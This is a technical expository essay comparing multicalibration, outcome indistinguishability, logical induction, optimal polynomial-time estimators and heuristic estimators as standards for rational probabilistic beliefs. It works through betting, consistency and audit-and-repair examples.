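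The two requirements also treat prices differently. A group in multicalibration may contain exactly the cases that receive a particular prediction, while a weighting in logical induction must vary continuously with prices. Kato illustrates the effect of this difference with an example from earlier work. Half of the cases have a price of 0.499 and their events always happen, while the other half have a price of 0.501 and their events never happen. A bettor who reacts to the exact price gains 0.501 per ticket. If the predictor rounds its prices to two decimals, every price becomes 0.50, half of the events happen, and the predictor is calibrated. A bettor who sees the unrounded prices earns only about 0.0005 per ticket if its stake may change by no more than the price does. Garrabrant and colleagues impose no such fixed limit. Their traders may switch from buying at 0.499 to selling at 0.501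 as long as the change is continuous, so they could still exploit these prices if the pattern continued.

The order of events matters too. In the example of sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, where each group is all true or all false depending on a remote digit of π, a logical inductor should price the sentences at about 0.5. If those prices are then audited on the first 1,111 sentences, the last group makes up 90% of the population and is easy to recognise from the sentence numbers. All of its sentences have the same truth value, so the prices are off by about 0.5 on each of them and fail even multiaccuracy.

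A predictor trained on a random sample of this population would easily pass the audit, because the sample would include sentences from the last group whose truth values were already known. The logical inductor has to price the whole group before anyone has determined the digit. Its prices fail the audit, but they are reasonable given what it could know at the time.

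## Whether passing the tests makes beliefs consistent with one another

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability compare the probabilities predicted for an event with how often it happens, while coherence concerns how the probabilities of different events fit together. Suppose an agent has separate predictors for two mutually exclusive events, A and B, and for "A or B". If each predictor passes its tests, and the tests can use all three probabilities as inputs, then on average the probabilities of A and B nearly sum to that of "A or B".

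### The gap as a test

For a case x, let a(x), b(x) and c(x) be the prices of A, B and "A or B", and let the gap be g(x) = a(x) + b(x) − c(x). In the election example, the prices were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the gap was 0.1. A bettor who sees all three prices can gain |g(x)| on every case by placing the three bets from that example, or the opposite bets if the gap is negative.

The same bettor can serve as a test. Let s(x) be 1 when the gap is positive, −1 when it is negative and 0 when there is none. Let A(x), B(x) and C(x) be 1 if A, B and "A or B" happen in case x, and 0 otherwise. Because A and B exclude each other, A(x) + B(x) = C(x) in every case, so the outcomes cancel and the average size of the gap is

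E|g| = E[s · (a − A)] + E[s · (b − B)] − E[s · (c − C)].

Each term on the right is the average profit or loss of a bettor who trades only one of the three tickets and whose stake is given by s. If each price passes this test within α, the average gap is at most 3α. The factor of 3 can't be lowered, because the prices of A and B might each be α too high on every case while the price of "A or B" is α too low.

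With α = 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.03. The gap could still be 0.3 on a tenth of the cases, so the agent may remain open to a Dutch book on any particular case. But the agent doesn't need to know that A and B exclude each other, because testing its predictions against outcomes enforces the rule. Hacking's agent had to know that they do before the rule applied to it. Logical inductors also learn such relationships without being told, though only in the long run.

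To ensure that the prices of A, B and "A or B" are consistent, the test must take all three as input or be powerful enough to compute them from the record. Suppose A happens in half of all cases and B is "not A", so that "A or B" is certain. The agent prices A at 0 or 1 and is always right. It prices "not A" at 0.5 in every case and the certain event at 1. Each of the three predictors is perfectly calibrated, yet the gap is 0.5 or −0.5 in every case. A bettor who trades tickets on "not A" and sees only their price breaks even on average. One who also sees the price of A can tell when to buy and when to sell, and gains 0.5 per ticket. This is also why Kato's bounds depended on whether the bettor could see one price or both.

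Other logical relationships work the same way. If A implies B, passing the test that trades whenever A's price exceeds B's keeps the average excess within 2α. If exactly one of k events must happen, their prices sum to within kα of 1 on average.

In general, suppose an efficient procedure reads the case and the prices of k events, then chooses a stake between −1 and 1 on each event. Its guaranteed profit on a case is never more than its actual profit, which averages at most kα if every price passes the corresponding test. Passing the tests therefore limits the Dutch books that an efficient procedure can find, but the limit weakens as the number of bets grows. It is 10α for the ten possible values of a digit, but for a thousand statements and α = 0.01 it is 10 per case, which is too weak to be useful. An agent that combines many beliefs therefore needs a much smaller tolerance.

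### Optimal estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, reaches a similar standard by asking for the best efficient guess at a hard question. In the motivating example, you see a car with the number plate 7614829, and a friend claims that the number is composite and offers odds of ten to one. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you know that roughly one in sixteen numbers of this size is prime, and you can see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to a little over 20%. At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1/11. The number is 271 × 28099, so you lose, but taking the bet was still right given what you could work out.

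Kosoy considers questions whose inputs x come from a probability distribution that depends on a size parameter k. Each input has a definite answer y(x), such as 1 if x is prime and 0 if it isn't. An estimator is a polynomial-time program P that outputs a number P(x). It is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a mean squared error lower by more than a negligible amount. In the simplest version, an amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/kᵈ for every d as k grows.

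A second condition, orthogonality, concerns tests instead of rival estimators. It requires that for every polynomial-time program S with bounded output,

E[(P(x) − y(x)) · S(x, P(x))]

is negligible. If P(x) is a price, S is the stake of a bettor who sees the case and the price, and the condition bars every polynomial-time bettor from making a noticeable average profit. Multiaccuracy has the same form, with S equal to 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, and multicalibration also lets S depend on the price.

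In Kosoy's setting, it makes little difference whether the test S sees the estimate, because S can run the estimator P itself. Seeing the estimate helps only when P tosses coins. The more important difference is in the limits on computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fix a class of groups and allow the predictor to be more complex than any procedure that recognises them. Kosoy limits both the estimator and its tests to polynomial time. The error is averaged over all cases, as in outcome indistinguishability, so a group that makes up a negligible share of the population gets no protection.

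Least squared error and orthogonality are nearly the same requirement. Suppose some test S with values between −1 and 1 has an average product with the error of c. Replacing P by P − cS lowers the mean squared error by at least c². So if no efficient program beats P by more than ε, no test can have a product larger than √ε. The argument in the other direction loses nothing. If Q is a rival estimator, then

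E[(Q − y)²] = E[(P − y)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − y)].

The middle term can't be negative, and the last term is negligible because a polynomial-time program can carry out the test Q − P. So Q can't do noticeably better than P.

Orthogonality also makes the estimator essentially unique. Suppose P and Q both satisfy it for the same questions. Their difference is again an efficient test, and

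E[(P − Q)²] = E[(P − y)(P − Q)] − E[(Q − y)(P − Q)].

Both terms on the right are negligible, so P and Q are close on nearly all cases. For a fixed tolerance α, using the sign of P − Q as the stake shows that the average distance between them is at most 2α.

Good accepted that two reasonable people could hold different probabilities, but two optimal estimators can't differ much. This uniqueness holds among predictors that the tests can reproduce. For the pseudorandom bits, the true answers and a constant 0.5 both pass every test, but no polynomial-time program can compute the true answers, so they aren't an estimator in Kosoy's sense and no test can use them.

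### Probability rules for efficient guesses

Several rules of probability then follow. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the sum of an optimal estimator for A and one for B is an optimal estimator for "A or B", because the errors add and so do their products with any test. By uniqueness, any other optimal estimator for "A or B" must be close to this sum. The first step is trivial, as Kosoy says, but it uses orthogonality, which must first be proved for an estimator known only to have the least squared error.

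Optimal estimators are also calibrated, within a margin that is larger for rarer estimates. If a share w of all cases receives an estimate between 0.7 and 0.8, the event happens in 70% to 80% of those cases, give or take √(ε/w). With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 if the range covers a quarter of all cases and 0.1 if it covers 1%.

Kosoy defines the estimate of A given M as an optimal estimator for questions drawn only from the cases where M holds, then proves the ratio formula that usually defines conditional probability. Dividing the estimate of "A and M" by the estimate of M produces such an estimator, once extreme values are cut off. Conversely, multiplying the estimate of M by the estimate of A given M gives an optimal estimator for "A and M". The tolerance grows by a factor of 1/Pr(M), so it is a hundred times larger if M holds in 1% of the cases.

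In a sense, estimates of A given M apply even where M is false. Suppose M is true of some inputs and false of others, but no efficient procedure can tell which, so the estimate of M never gets close to 0. Then any two optimal estimators of A given M nearly agree on all inputs, including those where M is false. So the question "what if M were true?" has a definite answer for an observer who can't tell that M is false, even though it has no useful answer in classical logic, where everything follows from a false mathematical assumption.

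None of this guarantees that an optimal estimator exists. Suppose there is only one yes-or-no question for each size k. Then at each size, either the program that always answers yes or the one that always answers no makes no error. An optimal estimator must do about as well as both programs at every k, so its error must be negligible. If no polynomial-time program can achieve that, no optimal estimator exists.

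Kosoy avoids this problem in two ways. One is to give every program some advice, a short string that depends on the size of the question and the time allowed but not on the question itself. With advice of logarithmic length, every family of questions has an estimator that is optimal in a weaker sense, where another estimator may do noticeably better at some time limits as long as these are rare. The proof is simple, because the advice specifies the best short program. But finding that program may take enormous computation, or be impossible.

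The other way works for questions that come with a supply of solved examples. For the hidden parities, whoever draws the secret string also knows the answer, so an estimator can generate many solved examples, run every short program on them, and answer the question at hand with the program that had the lowest squared error. It needs no advice beyond what generating the examples requires. No program will do noticeably better on these parities than a constant 1/2, which Kosoy proves to be an optimal estimator when the one-way function never sends two strings to the same value.

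### Two hidden bits

The rules above relate estimates to one another only through relationships that an efficient procedure can use. The following example, which is not from the papers discussed here, uses only the hidden parities to show how much this leaves out.

Let each case x contain two independent puzzles of this kind, and let f and h be their parities. No efficient procedure that reads x can tell the pair (f, h) from two tosses of a fair coin. Let E1 be the event that f = 1, and E2 the event that exactly one of f and h is 1 (f xor h = 1). Both events happen only when f = 1 and h = 0.

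The agent assigns probability 1/2 to E1, 1/2 to E2, and 1/4 to "E1 and E2". To an efficient observer, each event looks like a random event with its assigned probability, so each probability passes every efficient test, including tests that read all three. The probabilities also match those of two independent fair coin flips, so checking them against one another reveals no error.

Now suppose a bettor has worked out h but not f.

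| | What the bettor knows | Trades | Gain if f = 1 | Gain if f = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h = 0 | E1 and E2 are the same event | Buy "E1 and E2" at 1/4, sell E1 at 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| h = 1 | E1 and E2 exclude each other | Sell "E1 and E2" at 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The bettor is certain to gain 1/4 on every case. With a single hidden bit, a bettor could win only by knowing the outcome. Here the bettor has no idea whether E1 will happen or whether E2 will, but profits from knowing how they are related. That relationship follows from x, so the agent's beliefs contradict each other on every case by the strict standard, which assumes logical omniscience.

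The result doesn't conflict with the bound for efficient procedures, because choosing the right trades requires knowing h. A bettor who picks one of the two rows by tossing a coin gains 1/4 when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the bettor loses 3/4 if f = 1 and gains 1/4 if f = 0, an average loss of 1/4, so the bettor breaks even over many cases.

The agent can't fix this by changing the price of "E1 and E2". Coherence requires a price of 1/2 if h = 0 and 0 if h = 1. If the agent sets a price q between the two, a bettor who knows h and may trade one ticket on each event gains 1/2 − q for certain when h = 0 and q when h = 1. These gains average 1/4 whatever q is. Bettors who don't know h profit from any q other than 1/4. The prices for a digit of π behaved the same way.

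The example depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. If they do, an agent can pass every efficient test and still be certain to lose a large amount to someone who has done more computation, and it would be hard to name anything the agent should have done differently.

### Errors that an estimator can foresee

The agent with the two hidden bits looks consistent to efficient observers but inconsistent to the bettor who knows h, which raises the question of whose standard its errors should meet. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares two possible standards, the estimator's own and that of outside predictors.

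They consider a hypothetical program G that estimates the value of a mathematical expression Y from a set of arguments Π, as a mathematician might. They write its estimate as G(Y | Π). G uses only the arguments it is given and doesn't look for others. In their running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a sensible estimate for each is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. When all twenty digits are proved, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

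Some of the properties that earlier work required of such an estimator are forms of consistency. One is linearity, which means that the estimate of X + Y equals the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y. This is stronger than a bound of 3α on the average gap because it holds exactly in every instance, but it applies only to quantities written explicitly as sums. For example, an estimator may estimate the expression "2" as 2 but not yet estimate "2 · 2" as 4. Another is respect for proofs, which means that if an argument proves that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y must be at least 0.

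Christiano and colleagues add the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The first version of it, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. An estimator that has seen only the proof about √101 estimates Y at 90.5. Asked what its estimate will be once it has also seen the proof about √102, it should again answer 90.5. If it expected to move up, it should already have moved.

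The second version, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π. The first factor is the error of the estimate of Y, and the second, an estimate of some other quantity X, acts as the stake. This is Kosoy's condition with the average over cases replaced by the estimator's own judgement. The restriction on Π₂ matters, because whoever judges the error must know no more than whoever made it. Suppose X is the sixth digit of √101, the inner estimates use no arguments, and the judge has seen the proof that X is 5. The judge puts the error in Y at 90.5 − 90 = 0.5 and the stake at 4.5, so the product is 2.25 instead of 0.

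By this standard the agent with the two hidden bits has done nothing wrong. Before seeing an argument that settles h, an estimator in its position should put "E1 and E2" at 1/4. After seeing one, it should move to 1/2 or 0, which beforehand look equally likely to it and average 1/4. Only someone who knows more than the agent can see that the bettor is certain to gain.

But an estimator can meet its own standard and be badly wrong. For example, an estimator that expects every unproved digit to be a 9 puts Y at 180, then at 176 after learning that the first digit is 5. Each time, it expects the next proof to leave its estimate unchanged. It therefore cannot predict its own errors, but the nineteen remaining proofs will lower its estimate to 78. The desert forecaster who always expected rain also met its own standard while being wrong. Anyone who compares the estimates with the digits will soon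 notice that 9 is too high.

Christiano and colleagues raise two other difficulties. First, an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation without reasoning well about anything, by checking whether the expression it is given is one of its own estimates of Y and, if so, returning its current estimate of Y. They leave open whether the rule still constrains an estimator that must also be linear and respect proofs. Second, even the simplest consequence of either property involves G's estimate of its own output, so the properties are of little help in designing G.

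### Outside predictors

The alternative is to judge errors by an average over a distribution of expressions. Christiano and colleagues call an estimate F(Y) accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − F(Y)) · X] = 0, and multiaccurate with respect to a set of predictors if this holds for each of them. They borrow the term from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and later work on fairness. For example, let Y = 2u + 3v, where u and v are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3v has the right average and is uncorrelated with its own error. But it isn't accurate with respect to u, because the error is 2u and the average of 2u · u is 2.

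An estimate is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X can't lower its mean squared error. Linear regression on a set of predictors therefore always produces a multiaccurate estimate. This suggests a way to merge several arguments that each give an estimate of the same quantity. Christiano and colleagues try this method on two problems and have difficulties with both.

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n normal variables from their covariances. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables have three pairings, and twenty have 654,729,075. A sum over some of the pairings is a reasonable estimate, and it can cover many of them with little computation. If the twenty variables are split into blocks of four and paired only within blocks, multiplying five sums of three terms each covers 243 pairings.

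Merging two partial sums by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting these is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In their proof, one partial sum has a choice for each variable of a logical formula, the other has a choice for each way of satisfying each clause, and the pairings they share correspond to the assignments that make the formula true. They conjecture that no other method can merge the estimates both exactly and efficiently.

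Partial sums can be approximately merged in polynomial time when they don't overlap too closely. The algorithm estimates the overlap by drawing pairings from one sum and checking whether they belong to the other. It is still an open question whether an approximate merge that is also uncorrelated with its own error is always possible.

An auditor can check multiaccuracy for a lender just by sampling borrowers. A bettor's stakes lie between −1 and 1 and outcomes are 0 or 1, so sample averages converge quickly. The predictors here have no upper limit, so their sample averages can converge slowly. For example, the square of a product of twenty independent standard normal numbers has an average of 1 and a variance of about 3.5 billion, because rare, enormous values make up most of the average. The obstacle is therefore serious for estimating arbitrary quantities, but much less so for pricing events.

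The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a square matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing the permanent is intractable for large matrices. Christiano and colleagues take three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries, and merge them by regression over matrices with standard normal entries. The result is multiaccurate with respect to all three. For two-by-two matrices, their formula reduces to the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the estimate based on the sum of all entries, plus 1/2.

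The matrix with rows (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) has permanent 1.01. The row and column estimates are both 1.01 and the estimate from the total is about 13.26, so the merged estimate is about −10.7, although a matrix with only positive entries can't have a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues know of a natural way to combine the three estimates that never makes this mistake, but it isn't accurate with respect to those estimates. They conclude that the approach through outside predictors is unlikely to succeed.

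For the permanent, that conclusion depends on having only three predictors. A test that equals 1 when all the entries are positive and the estimate is negative, and 0 otherwise, is easy to compute. The merged estimator fails it, because its errors on the cases the test picks out all have the same sign. If the class included such a test, an estimator could pass and still give negative estimates for positive matrices only if those estimates were rare or small on average. A proof that the permanent is positive rules them out for every positive matrix, which no test of average error can do. Christiano and colleagues also want an estimator to be held to whichever arguments it is given, rather than to a class of observers fixed in advance, and this is how they distinguish their aim from an earlier proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak.

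### Questions that are never settled

Prices can be checked against outcomes only if someone learns the outcomes, and Kosoy restricts the theory for this reason. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a predictable time. It is much less clear what a probability means for the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, is the sum of its smaller divisors, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists.) An odd perfect number might exist but take a very long time to find. If none exists, direct checking can never establish that, though a proof might for someone who trusts the axioms.

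Some tests can be run without knowing the answers. The additivity gap depends only on the prices, and if the three prices for a question miss additivity by 0.3, at least one of them is off from the truth by 0.1 or more. Christiano and colleagues can also calculate averages over problems they could never solve individually. Changing the sign of every entry in a matrix's first row reverses the sign of its permanent, so the average permanent over matrices with standard normal entries must be 0, and an estimator whose average isn't 0 is wrong. But this method needs a distribution with a convenient symmetry, which a single open conjecture doesn't have. An estimator's own standard applies to any expression, settled or not, which is its main advantage over multiaccuracy. However, nothing outside the estimator corrects it unless someone supplies an argument.

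Logical induction prices all sentences, including those that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that a market which paid only for proofs would measure provability rather than truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every plausible world. The two authors also object that it does not use the structure of sentences with "there is" and "for all", and that it relies on one set of axioms but gives no reason to believe them.

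The first objection is too strong as stated, because "there is an odd perfect number" follows from any particular example, and prices respect such implications in the limit. But if no odd perfect number exists and the axioms can't prove this, the price of "n is an odd perfect number" tends to 0 for every n, while the price of "there is an odd perfect number" stays above 0 forever, because some plausible world always makes it true.

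Designing a better ticket is difficult. A ticket on "Bob will die" can pay when he dies, and one on "Bob is immortal" can pay at once and require the holder to return the money if he dies. Many mathematical statements fit neither pattern. Checking all numbers up to t and letting t grow does not always settle a statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y …". For example, the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number is false, yet it holds among the numbers up to t for every t, since t is the largest of them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for valuing tickets can approach the right payoff for every sentence once sentences may contain four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all".

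Their alternative turns each ticket into a game between its holder and an opponent. The holder of a ticket on "there is an x with property P" may exchange it for a ticket on "at least one number in this list has property P", for any finite list the holder chooses. For "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the list, and the holder must accept a ticket on "every number in this list has property P". The players continue until a finite computation can check the remaining claim, and the result determines the payment.

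A trader in an ordinary prediction market has a reason to bid up to the probability that a claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that traders in their game do not always have this reason, and connect the game's prices with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to produce it. A ticket on "there is an odd perfect number" is worth only its holder's chance of naming one. Someone who is 30% confident that such a number exists, but has no hope of finding it, should pay almost nothing for that ticket and almost 1 for a ticket on the claim that there are none.

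## What it costs to pass the tests

An agent whose predictions fail a test can use the failure to improve them. By Kosoy's argument about squared error, if a bettor profits on average by betting against the predictions, moving them slightly in the direction of the bets brings them closer to the true rates. Dwork and colleagues repeat this step until no bettor in the class profits, and the number of repetitions limits how complicated the final predictor needs to be.

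### Audit and repair

The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for every case. In each round it measures every distinguisher's advantage against the current predictor. If no advantage exceeds ε, the algorithm stops, and the predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability by definition. Otherwise it picks a distinguisher D whose advantage exceeds ε and repairs the predictions.

Let b(x) be the stake of the bettor that corresponds to D, and let c = E[b(x) · (r(x) − p(x))] be that bettor's average profit, which is negative if the bettor loses. The repaired prediction is

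p′(x) = p(x) + c · b(x),

cut off at 0 and 1. If the bettor profits, the repair raises the price of every ticket that the bettor buys and lowers the price of every ticket that the bettor sells. If the bettor loses, the prices move the other way.

To see that the repairs must end, consider the average squared distance between predictions and true rates, E[(r − p)²]. Nobody can observe this quantity, but we can prove that it falls. Cutting a prediction off at 0 or 1 never moves it away from the true rate, so we can ignore the cut-off. Then

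E[(r − p)²] − E[(r − p − cb)²] = 2c · E[b(r − p)] − c² · E[b²].

The first term on the right is 2c². Stakes lie between −1 and 1, so the second term takes away at most c². Each repair therefore lowers the squared distance by at least c², which is more than ε². A prediction of 0.5 is never more than 0.5 from the true rate, so the squared distance starts at 1/4 or less, and it can't fall below 0. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1/(4ε²) repairs, or 2,500 for a tolerance of 0.01. (Dwork and colleagues shift the predictions by only half as much, which guarantees a fall of 3ε²/4 per round and a bound of the same order.)

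Each repair extends the circuit that computes the predictions by two copies of D (one for each outcome) and some arithmetic. D can read the current prediction directly, because the old circuit has already computed it. If every distinguisher has size s and the arithmetic takes no more than s operations, each repair adds at most 3s. The final predictor therefore has size O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε². With s = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 75 million operations, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the true rates are, but it is far larger if the distinguishers can query the predictor about other cases or read its code.

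The same argument applies to an agent that prices k events for each case, with tests that may read all k prices before trading one of the tickets. The squared distances for the k events add up to at most k/4 at the start, and each repair lowers the total by more than ε², so k/(4ε²) repairs are enough. Once all the tests pass, the earlier limit on guaranteed profit becomes kε for the k tickets together. To keep that profit below 0.01 with ten tickets, the agent needs a tolerance of 0.001 and at most 2.5 million repairs. With a thousand tickets, it needs a tolerance of 0.00001 and up to 2.5 trillion repairs. That is a lot of work, but for a given limit on profit, the maximum number of repairs grows with the cube of k, while the k events can turn out in as many as 2ᵏ ways.

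### Four types of borrower

A small example shows how the repairs change individual predictions. Suppose there are four equally common types of borrower, with true repayment rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The test class has two groups, one containing types 1 and 2 and the other types 1 and 3. Every prediction starts at 0.5. Each repair shifts every prediction in a group by the group's average error, as in the version Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use.

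For multiaccuracy, only the average prediction in each group matters. The first group has an average rate of 0.7, so the first repair raises types 1 and 2 to 0.7. The second group's predictions are then 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6 instead of 0.7, so the next repair raises type 1 to 0.8 and type 3 to 0.6. The first group's average is now 0.05 too high, so the third repair lowers it. Each correction is half the size of the previous one, and the predictions settle at about 0.77, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.50.

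Both groups now have the right average, but every type's prediction is wrong. The predictions for types 2 and 3 were exactly right and are now 0.13 too high. Type 4 belongs to neither group, so its prediction stays at 0.50 although its true rate is 0.1. The average squared distance has still fallen, from 0.08 to about 0.053. The proof guarantees improvement only on average across the population, so a repair can make the predictions for some people worse.

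For multicalibration, the algorithm audits each group separately at each predicted value. We also add the whole population to the class as a third group. The repairs can then go as follows.

| Audited group and prediction | Types it contains | Their average true rate | Predictions after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types 1 and 2, at 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Types 1 and 3, at 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 |
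| Types 1 and 2, at 0.7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Everyone, at 0.5 | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.9, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 |
| Types 1 and 2, at 0.37 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.37, 0.37 |
| Types 1 and 3, at 0.37 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.37 |
| Everyone, at 0.37 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |

The algorithm recovers all four rates, although no group in the class consists of a single type. After the first repair, the predictions carry information about who belongs to the first group, so the second audit can isolate type 1. The fourth repair makes two correct predictions wrong, and later repairs correct them.

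The third group matters as much as the stricter requirement. Without it, the repairs stop after the third row with type 4 still at 0.5, and a predictor that gives types 1, 2 and 3 all 0.7 also passes. If we add the whole population to the multiaccuracy test and repair the three groups in turn, the predictions also approach the four true rates, but only from some starting points. Predictions of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have the right average in all three groups, so they are multiaccurate and need no repair, although only the true rates are multicalibrated on all three.

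### Small groups and the original bound

The general algorithm shifts predictions by the bettor's average profit over the whole population, so it corrects small groups slowly. If a group contains 1% of the population and its predictions are 0.5 too low, a repair raises them by only 0.005. Shifting the group by its full average error is much faster. If the group has a share w of the population and an average error e, this shift reduces the squared distance by w · e².

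The original bound for multicalibration comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. They divide the predictions into about 1/α narrow bands, where α is the tolerance, and audit each group within each band. The audit ignores any band that contains less than about α² of a group. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, each repaired set therefore has at least about α²γ of the population. The average error on that set is at least of order α, so each repair reduces the squared distance by at least order α⁴γ. The number of repairs is therefore O(1/(α⁴γ)), and the predictor has size O(s/(α⁴γ)) if a circuit of size s can recognise each group. For multiaccuracy, the algorithm repairs whole groups and needs only O(1/(α²γ)) repairs. None of these bounds depends on how many groups the class contains.

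With a tolerance of 0.05, 20 bands and groups of at least 1%, this argument gives a bound of 4 million repairs. Averaging the predictions within each band at the end can increase the error by as much as 0.05. If we instead translate the same requirement into outcome indistinguishability with a tolerance of 0.00000125 and run the general algorithm, the bound is 160 billion repairs.

An agent can also pass the tests without losing accuracy. The algorithm can start from any predictor the agent already has, instead of from 0.5, and each repair brings that predictor closer to the true rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any collection of rival predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared distance from the true rates exceeds that of the best rival by less than 6α. To find it, the algorithm adds to the test class groups of cases for which a rival makes similar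 predictions. If the repairs then change the rival's predictions a lot, they must also make them substantially more accurate.

### Finding the failing test

The audit is the hard part. The simplest audit tries every test in the class, which is feasible for some classes. If records contain 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four of them. But the number of circuits of size 10,000 has tens of thousands of digits, so no computer could try them all.

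Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that searching efficiently for a failing test is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a problem that learning theorists had already studied. The learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. A group's score is the average of these labels, with the sign flipped for cases outside the group. If some group in the class scores above a threshold ρ, the learner must return a function with values between −1 and 1 that scores above a smaller threshold τ. This function may lie outside the class. "Agnostic" means that the labels needn't follow any rule in the class, and "weak" means that τ may be much smaller than ρ.

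A weak agnostic learner can do the audit. The algorithm first corrects the overall average of one band of predictions. It then labels each case in the band with half the difference between its prediction and its outcome, and labels all other cases 0. If the predictions in the band are too high on average for some large group, membership in that group correlates with these labels, and if they are too low, it correlates with the labels' negatives. In either case the learner returns some function that also has such a correlation, and the algorithm shifts the predictions in the band slightly to reduce it. This lowers the squared distance by an amount of order τ², even if the function describes no group in the class. The number of calls to the learner is polynomial in 1/α, 1/γ and 1/τ.

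Conversely, any method of producing multicalibrated predictors gives a weak agnostic learner. We train a predictor on the labels, multicalibrated on the class and the whole population, and answer 1 where its prediction is positive and −1 where it is negative. If a group in the class has mostly positive labels, its predictions must be mostly positive too, and calibration on the whole population ensures that the signs of the predictions match the labels on average. (A constant answer is enough if the group is very small or the labels are lopsided overall.) The learner can achieve any τ up to the smaller of ρ/4 − 4α and ρ − 2γ. For example, ρ = 0.4, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05 allow τ = 0.06.

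The equivalence suggests that multicalibration is hard to achieve for rich classes, because theorists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning a multicalibrated predictor can take at least |C|ᵗ steps, where |C| is the number of groups and t > 0 is a constant.

This can happen with secret keys. Cryptographers use families of functions with one function per key. Anyone with the key can compute its function quickly, but to anyone else the values look like fair coin tosses. Such families exist if one-way functions do. Let the keys have 128 bits, and let the test class contain one group for each key, made up of the cases where that key's function equals 1. Suppose the event happens exactly for the members of one of these groups, and the agent doesn't know which.

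A small circuit with the right key built in passes every test. 200 outcomes are almost certainly enough data to identify that key, because a wrong key matches all of them with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰ and there are only 2¹²⁸ keys. But to find the right key, the agent may have to search through about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. Until it finds the key, it can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, which is 0.5 too low for the group defined by the right key.

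The agent fails a test in its class, yet no efficient bettor can exploit the failure, because the bettor would have to find the secret key that the test contains. Passing every test of a given size is therefore harder than being safe from every efficient search for a test. Traders in logical induction, and the tests in the simplest version of Kosoy's theory, are closer to efficient searches. Each is a single program that must work on longer and longer inputs, so it can't contain a new secret key for every length.

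### How many outcomes the agent needs

Even with unlimited computation, an agent needs enough outcomes to tell a real fault in its predictions from a chance pattern. Recent work measures how many it needs using a slightly different definition of multicalibration error. A bettor chooses one group to trade in and decides at each price whether to buy or sell. The error is the largest profit any such bettor can make, averaged over the whole population, so small groups count for less than in the original definition.

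Calibration alone takes little data, because the agent only has to estimate the overall average within ε and predict it for everyone. The estimate takes about 1/ε² outcomes. The rates that follow leave out constant factors and all logarithmic factors except those in the number of groups.

Requiring the predictions to survive N tests costs a factor of only log N. The probability that a sample misstates one test's profit by more than ε shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so about log N/ε² outcomes are enough to measure all N profits accurately. But the bettor in the new definition has many strategies. If the agent uses about 1/ε different prices, there are 2 to the power 1/ε ways of choosing between buying and selling at each of them, and the logarithm of that number is about 1/ε. Together with the choice of a group, this suggests a cost of

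1/ε³ + log|G|/ε²

outcomes, where |G| is the number of groups. This counting doesn't prove that an agent can learn such predictions from so few outcomes, but it gives the right answer.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ outcomes are both necessary and sufficient if the number of groups grows as some fixed power of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, that is about a million outcomes, compared with 10,000 for calibration alone. The lower bound holds even with relatively few groups and a simple population, made up of about 1/ε kinds of case whose true rates rise in steps from one kind to the next. The groups in the proof are chosen so that anyone who passes the tests must predict nearly the right rate for most kinds. Learning the rate for one kind to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases of that kind, so learning the rates for most of them takes about 1/ε³ cases in total.

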